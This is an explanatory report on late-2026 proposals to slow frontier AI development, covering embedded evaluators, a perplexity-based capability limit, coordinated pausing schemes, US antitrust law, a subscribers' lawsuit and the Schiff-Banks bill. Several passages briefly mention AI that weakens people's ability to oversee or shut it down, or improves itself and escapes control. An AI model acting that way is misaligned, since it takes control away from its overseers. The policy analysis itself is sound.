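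Under Amodei's plan, evaluators from an organisation such as METR get desks, badges, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of internal risk-assessment teams. They may talk to employees directly and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company may remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator with this access could confirm, for example, that a training run planned for November had not started by Christmas.

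By the end of November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The blogger Zvi, who covers AI developers closely and supports embedding evaluators, says they have had less access than promised because the companies have intellectual property to protect. In METR's November study, Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had considered most informative. Some of it may have been legitimately secret, but readers cannot tell.

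Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more basic objection. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but Karpf says those supervisors have influence only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He adds that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineers nearby will eventually apply for an engineering job. He expects the arrangement to resemble Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

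Evaluators also need something to measure. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who spoke on ChinaTalk, argues that nobody can measure the frontier. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower is better. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 on OpenAI's test data. A newer model began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further large changes at about 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 gave the correct next piece a typical probability of 40% and the newer model 47%, and OpenAI expects the further changes at about 50%.

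Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross a common limit until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Such a limit would be much easier to check than a promise to go slower if everyone used the same test, but at present they don't. The figures come from OpenAI's private computer code, so outsiders cannot reproduce them. Pachocki also admits that letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still build something dangerous.

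### Why Amodei wants a law

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, submit it to testing by the government or licensed organisations, and accept embedded evaluators. After training a significantly more capable model, they would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. An agency would set safety requirements for each level of capability and could block training or deployment by developers that did not meet them.

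His reason was that even if Anthropic and most others operate safely, "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public, as Stanton quotes him. In September he had already called regulation the most effective method because it reached companies unwilling to cooperate, in a passage quoted by The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Events that autumn supported him, as Meta opposed a joint slowdown and Google expressed support but then released four models. A promise from Anthropic and OpenAI does not bind Meta or Google, whereas a law would bind all of them and remove the need for each to trust the rest.

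A few hours later, OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety techniques improve. Altman and Brockman argue that a developer that slows down alone cannot know whether others are doing the same, and they propose that developers agree on standards. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI gives governments no specific role and does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without these answers, the proposal has the same weakness as the open letter of 2023.

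A law would not bind Chinese developers, so the catch-up calculation would still apply, with L now measured from the best American developer to the best Chinese one. Congress would also have to pass it. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

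Until then, Anthropic is testing a much shorter waiting period on itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety research. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety. The two kinds of research can be hard to separate, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to customers.

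### Whether the plan mainly serves Anthropic

Some critics see the whole effort as regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that protect it from competition. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that he thought Clark and Amodei were not faking their fears. Sacks argued in 2026 that if Amodei really believed frontier AI could end humanity, he had no business running Anthropic.

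People can sincerely favour rules that also help them. Karpf grants that Amodei means what he writes, but points out that each proposal benefits Anthropic, which already follows most of them. The American Conservative adds that start-ups could not bear the burden. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic is also paying another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

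Amodei answers that the regulation he supports applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. That depends on the law's compute threshold. A passage in Hot Air claims that sample legislation circulated by Anthropic covers models trained with 10^25 operations, about 1% of what today's largest models use, while the laws of California and New York start at 10^26. If so, the draft would cover many companies well behind the frontier, and Congress could fix this by raising the threshold. Amodei would also let evaluators come directly from the government, which would partly meet Karpf's objection.

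The charge of capture fits the speed limit less well. The limit applies to a model that is significantly more capable than existing ones, so it restricts the leading developer most. If Anthropic leads, it is asking for a rule that helps its rivals catch up. Some critics say instead that Anthropic has fallen behind and wants the others to wait, but that does not easily explain why it postponed its own training first. American DNA makers also support a screening law that would burden their less careful rivals, and their interest in it does not show that screening is useless.

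Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, said in response to the November essay that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Zvi supports most of the five principles but expects that a developer could satisfy many of them on paper. For instance, it is easy to write a risk report that meets the law but reveals little. He also thinks Anthropic speeds up the race by taking part in it, even if it pulls other developers towards better safety practices.

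Amodei replies that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. His point about authoritarian states is a good argument against an American pause only if China does not join it. His own third step includes a full pause as the highest level of agreement. Zvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part.

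## Whether AI developers may lawfully agree to slow down

Amodei wants developers to agree on limits to the pace of progress, but American courts usually condemn agreements among rivals to reduce output without considering the rivals' reasons. No court has decided whether that rule covers an AI slowdown. Six days after his September essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic and three of its rivals, alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow down. The legal risk depends heavily on how developers arrange a slowdown, and is greatest for the arrangements most likely to last.

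### A pause that starts when a model fails a test

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), set out a detailed scheme with five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to develop a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, along with similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models of their own.
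4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and makes it safer.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold.

This pause would start only when a test found something dangerous, unlike the one proposed in the 2023 open letter. Developers would also restrict access to similar models already on the market and stop publishing related research. They could not publish the weights of a frontier model.

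The scheme does not define how dangerous a model must be to fail, or how similar another model must be to count. Companies could exploit vague definitions. Alaga and Schuett warn that a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, while the leader might trigger one dishonestly to hold its rivals back.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assessed four proposed versions of a coordinated slowdown by AI developers under Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

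| Version | Who enforces the pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Little |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, through contractual penalties | Considerable; the per se rule may apply |
| Mutual auditor | An auditor with a separate contract with each developer | Uncertain; some argument for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | None from obeying the law |

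Under voluntary pausing, developers publish their test results and the public presses them to stop if the results are alarming. Each company decides for itself, so there is no agreement to challenge. Alaga and Schuett like this version least, because a single developer that carries on might cause severe harm.

In a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract to commission outside tests, tell each other about failures and jointly stop work. A large penalty would discourage a company from breaking the contract, but the company could still pay it and carry on. Felstead sees considerable legal risk because the companies would be agreeing to curtail research and supply.

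Alaga and Schuett suggest developers could instead make separate agreements with the Frontier Model Forum, which would require every member to pause. They imagine this would avoid the antitrust problem, but note that they are not antitrust experts. They are probably too optimistic. The film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* also dealt with a go-between, and the Supreme Court still found an agreement among them. Under a membership rule, every developer would likewise know that the plan depended on the others.

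Using a mutual auditor raises a similar difficulty. Each developer hires the same auditor, pauses when the auditor reports a failure at any of them, and resumes only with the auditor's permission. Alaga and Schuett consider this version close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what developers might accept. Felstead objects that one firm's failed test would still cut another firm's output. He thinks the developers could reasonably argue that the agreement should be judged under the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and the tests left no room for discretion.

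Felstead compares AI developers to sports teams, which must agree on rules before they can sell a match. The comparison is not very close, since AI developers already sell their models without agreeing on anything. He also raises the possibility of treating the auditor as a standard-setting body. A federal statute requires courts to apply the rule of reason to genuine standards work, but a standard that stops development altogether would be unusual.

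### How the safeguards become evidence

Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the features that make a pause work also prove that the companies agreed to it. Suppose five developers sign a contract not to start a large training run before January. They let an auditor into their data centres and set a penalty of $1 billion for starting early. Each can stop without fearing that the others will secretly continue. But a plaintiff could use the same contract to show who agreed, what they gave up, for how long, and what the penalty was for breaking the agreement. Going without a contract would weaken the plaintiff's case, but it would also give the developers less reason to trust one another.

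When Anthropic conditionally offered to slow down in June 2026, it wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who settles disputes. These requirements are sensible, and each would add a clause to the agreement.

A single commitment can also combine a lawful promise with a risky one. OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead observes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to consent to its help. The clause is so vague that OpenAI may never have to act on it, since a typical trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

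Even if a court applied the rule of reason, *Professional Engineers* would make it hard to defend a pause on safety grounds. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. But a company's lawyers also have to consider that testing this argument in court might expose the company to years of litigation, triple damages, and suits by state attorneys general whom federal officials cannot restrain.

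### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Their central claim, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), is that the companies reached an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, through Amodei's essay and the replies of Altman, Musk and Hassabis.

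The plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several developers signed a statement on slowing automated AI development. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down and asked the government to support a global effort, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

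The plaintiffs claim that subscribers get less for their money if AI improves more slowly than it would under competition. They object to what they call a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies control safety through private agreements.

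Subscribers should find it easier than X did to show antitrust injury, because they buy from the companies that allegedly stopped competing. Proving how much they lost is harder. Suppose an agreement delayed a model by six weeks, and the model would have made a $20 monthly subscription worth 10% more. Each subscriber would lose about $2.80. Damages for ten million subscribers would be about $28 million, or $83 million after tripling. But when the plaintiffs sued, none of the four companies was known to have delayed a model because of the essay.

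The only ruling known so far is procedural and does not settle whether the companies agreed to anything. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge refused to separate the company from the case.

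### Whether public essays and replies can be an agreement

Companies can make an illegal agreement without signing anything or meeting in private. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs accuse the four companies of "publicly agreeing" to pace the frontier. Their strongest evidence is Altman's reply, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). He agreed on pacing, then praised independent evaluators and said "we will do the same".

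However, that promise concerned evaluators, and admitting them does not reduce output. On pace, nobody named a speed, a date or a model.

Altman also wrote that OpenAI saw no need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin "providing this confidence". A plaintiff could use this to argue that he knew the plan was legally doubtful and went ahead. The statement could equally mean that OpenAI intended to start with measures that need no exemption, such as the evaluators.

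The companies' later conduct mostly helps them against a claim that they agreed to slow down. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept releasing new models. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents with its own agents, so under *Twombly* the pauses are weak evidence of an agreement.

Some of the evidence supports the plaintiffs. The July statement suggests that a company acts against its own interest if it slows down alone, and acting that way can be a sign of coordination. Anthropic has since postponed a training run, though no incident prompted it. If OpenAI or Google announced a similar delay with no reason of its own, the plaintiffs would have a much stronger case. For now, they can show that several executives hold the same opinion, but they have little evidence that any of them promised a rival to act on it.

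The FTC can also act against a firm that invites a rival to collude, even if the rival never accepts. In 2006 it took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a public call with analysts to tell its only rival how their price war could end. The FTC did not need to prove that the rival agreed, because the FTC Act covers more conduct than Section 1. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under that act, so this risk comes from the government. Amodei can reduce it by asking for a law, since *Noerr* protects genuine lobbying.

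### What the Schiff-Banks bill would allow

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. One House member from each party also backed it. The fullest public case for the bill is *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in Just Security by members of the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors.

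The bill protects cooperation against six kinds of risk, in which AI could:

- fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or be developed by them, in a way that seriously threatens national security, including through distillation;
- substantially help someone to make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health;
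- substantially weaken people's ability to oversee it or shut it down;
- improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these;
- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of those four countries.

This list covers Amodei's main fears, including AI that builds better AI and escapes control. It omits unemployment and discrimination, so developers who paused to give workers time to adjust would get no protection.

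Section 3 has two exemptions. One lets companies exchange information and assistance about a covered risk, and the other lets them agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. The protection extends to the FTC's statute and largely to state antitrust law, so it covers more than any promise from a federal agency would.

Before they start a joint delay, companies must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need approval, and there is no waiting period, so developers could stop training as soon as they have sent the notice. This would be useful after an alarming test. The requirement to name a specific risk suits Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which a failed test identifies the risk, better than a general limit on pace, which may rest only on a belief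 that AI is moving too fast.

The notices would be secret, so customers might not learn that their suppliers had agreed to slow down. The department could use the notices only to seek an injunction, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. Felstead's own proposal, in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), is stricter. The federal law on joint research now excludes agreements to restrict output, and he would amend it to allow restrictions linked to a specific danger. The process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review.

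Companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing covered risks, so no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action can serve another purpose. A pause is likely to have other attractions, such as saving money on computing and giving a developer that has fallen behind a chance to catch up. Suppose a finance director writes that a pause would let the company put off buying $2 billion of chips. A court would have to decide whether the saving was one of the company's purposes or just a welcome side effect.

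The exemption is a defence, so the developers must prove that they probably acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. A subscriber could still sue, and the developers would often have to hand over internal documents before a judge could decide whether the exemption applied. Just Security presents this burden of proof as a safeguard against abuse. It would deter a sham pause, but it would also leave honest developers with some of the uncertainty the bill is supposed to remove.

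The bill's exemption for sharing information bars price fixing, dividing markets, monopolising and boycotts, but its exemption for joint delays has no such list. This could matter a great deal for holdouts inside the United States. Alaga and Schuett suggest that cloud providers could enforce a pause by refusing computing power to developers that ignore it. If several providers agreed to do this, they would be limiting the "development" and "training" of AI, which the exemption for joint delays literally covers.

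A judge might well reject that reading, since American courts interpret antitrust exemptions narrowly. But the companies could reply that Congress had banned boycotts in one exemption but not in the other. Alaga and Schuett advise American developers to avoid retaliating against non-participants. If the sponsors agree, they could add the ban to the other exemption.

**Injunctions.** The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a joint delay if the companies failed to prove their defence. A court could also stop a delay undertaken in good faith if the Attorney General showed that it was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. A long delay could use up the American lead over Chinese developers outside the agreement, and the department could argue that this made the first of the six risks worse. An administration that opposed slowing down could use this argument against almost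 any long delay.

The bill does not appear to have become law. In mid-November, antitrust experts were still debating whether Congress should create an exemption. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Schiff's party will control both houses in the next Congress, which may help the bill pass, but President Trump could veto it.

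### Guidance, an exemption or a legal duty

Officials from both parties have been sceptical of an exemption. Mondaq quotes Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He is concerned that large developers would win permission to cooperate along with rules that keep new competitors out. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products and contain no exception for AI.

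Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that current law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety and invited developers to bring him their concerns. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under Biden, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it.

Kanter is probably right about joint testing and warnings about security flaws. But his answer is less useful for a joint slowdown, because people dispute whether a slowdown counts as legitimate. Mondaq similarly treats sharing information about threats as safer, and talks about release dates or the pace of innovation as closer to a violation. A reassuring meeting with Woodward would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing.

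The developers have asked for different things. Amodei wants the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would let companies discuss limits on progress but might not let them adopt any. An agency also cannot waive the rights of private plaintiffs or states, so full protection would have to come from Congress. Altman welcomed federal safety rules but saw no need to wait for them. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

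Some evidence suggests that antitrust law holds companies back. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it. But companies may find the law a convenient excuse. Just Security calls antitrust fear a central factor limiting cooperation, but acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also play a part.

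Guidance would be the quickest remedy. The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on cooperation among competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent. In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into replacing them. RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several others asked for the new guidelines to cover AI safety, and Woodward's department was considering this in September.

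The agencies did something similar in April 2014, when they announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies still felt uncertain, and Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. That exemption covered technical information such as signs of an attack, so it is a good model for warnings about distillation but a poor one for a pause.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption, but the most common view was that guidance would help. Several favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. These often take months, and one expert asked for faster replies. Another warned that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids agencies and courts to weigh safety against lost competition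 at all. The Chamber did not publish numbers, and its question grouped guidance with an exemption, so the answers only roughly indicate expert opinion.

One of the experts preferred to regulate frontier models in advance. Felstead says the cleanest solution is a legal duty to stop at set capability levels, but that it is also the least likely to happen soon. Alaga and Schuett also want such a duty eventually. The options would restrain different parties.

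| Measure | Would federal agencies still sue? | Could subscribers or states still sue? | Would it bind a developer that refused to join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Unlikely, unless they changed their minds | Yes | No |
| Business review letter | Unlikely, if the developers kept to the plan | Yes | No |
| Schiff-Banks exemption | Only if they disputed the purpose or the effect on risk | Yes, but they would lose if the developers proved their defence | No |
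| Legal duty to pause | No, for obeying it | No, for obeying it | Yes, within the country |

A legal duty also removes the evidence problem, because a regulator can monitor and fine developers without any agreement among them. Ferguson's worry about moats also applies to a legal duty, and Congress would have to write one that small developers could afford to comply with.

### Whether Project Glasswing was a joint refusal

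Anthropic first released its Mythos model only to selected partners, who used it to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. It could be argued that this programme, Project Glasswing, was already a joint refusal to deal, carried out without any exemption. The partners received a tool that other companies, possibly including their competitors, could not buy. A security firm with access could find weaknesses that a rival without access would miss.

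The argument is weak if Anthropic chose the partners itself, since *Colgate* would then protect the choice. The refusal would be joint if the partners had agreed among themselves to keep their rivals out, or had pressed Anthropic to do so, as Broadway-Hale pressed appliance makers. A list of partners does not prove either, and agreeing terms with each partner does not make the refusal joint. The case would be harder for Anthropic if some partners also developed frontier models and promised to restrict those models in the same way.

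OpenAI also gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners first, at the government's request. Limited releases like these could delay distillation by Chinese developers. But if several American companies have comparable models, a distiller needs access to only one of them. Just Security therefore argues that the companies would have to coordinate their limited releases, and that a court might condemn this as an agreement to restrict output. The second exemption in the Schiff-Banks bill would cover such an agreement.

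Even then, the delay might be short. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, a more constrained relative of Mythos, to develop its Kimi K3 model. The American government had placed both Anthropic models under export controls for 18 days.

Coordination could also give the government more time to test new models. A recent executive order calls for a voluntary 30-day review before developers release them. If only one company offered 90 days, its rivals could reach customers two months sooner, but an agreement among all of them to wait 90 days would again look like a limit on output.

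### Developers beyond the reach of an exemption

An exemption permits companies to cooperate but does not require them to. If Congress passed the Schiff-Banks bill, Moonshot could continue training its next model. China Daily, a state newspaper, compared Amodei's proposal to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list, and said a framework without China was "not quite global".

Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that fears of China catching up during a pause were exaggerated. They expected any pause to be too short to matter, and American chip controls to slow Chinese developers. They believed that fear of the Communist Party's reaction gave Chinese companies less incentive to build frontier language models. That last reason is much less convincing now, given the steady flow of Chinese flagship models in 2026. The chip controls still help, but a short pause now uses up a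 larger part of a lead that Meserole puts at only four to six months.

An American exemption would also not change European law. Developers with European customers would still have to show that a pause met the conditions of Article 101(3), including that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit. Safer models might satisfy that condition, but the developers would have to prove it to a European authority.

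A Chinese developer such as Moonshot would have a legal reason to stay out of a pause, because agreeing to one could expose it to American antitrust law and ignoring one would not.
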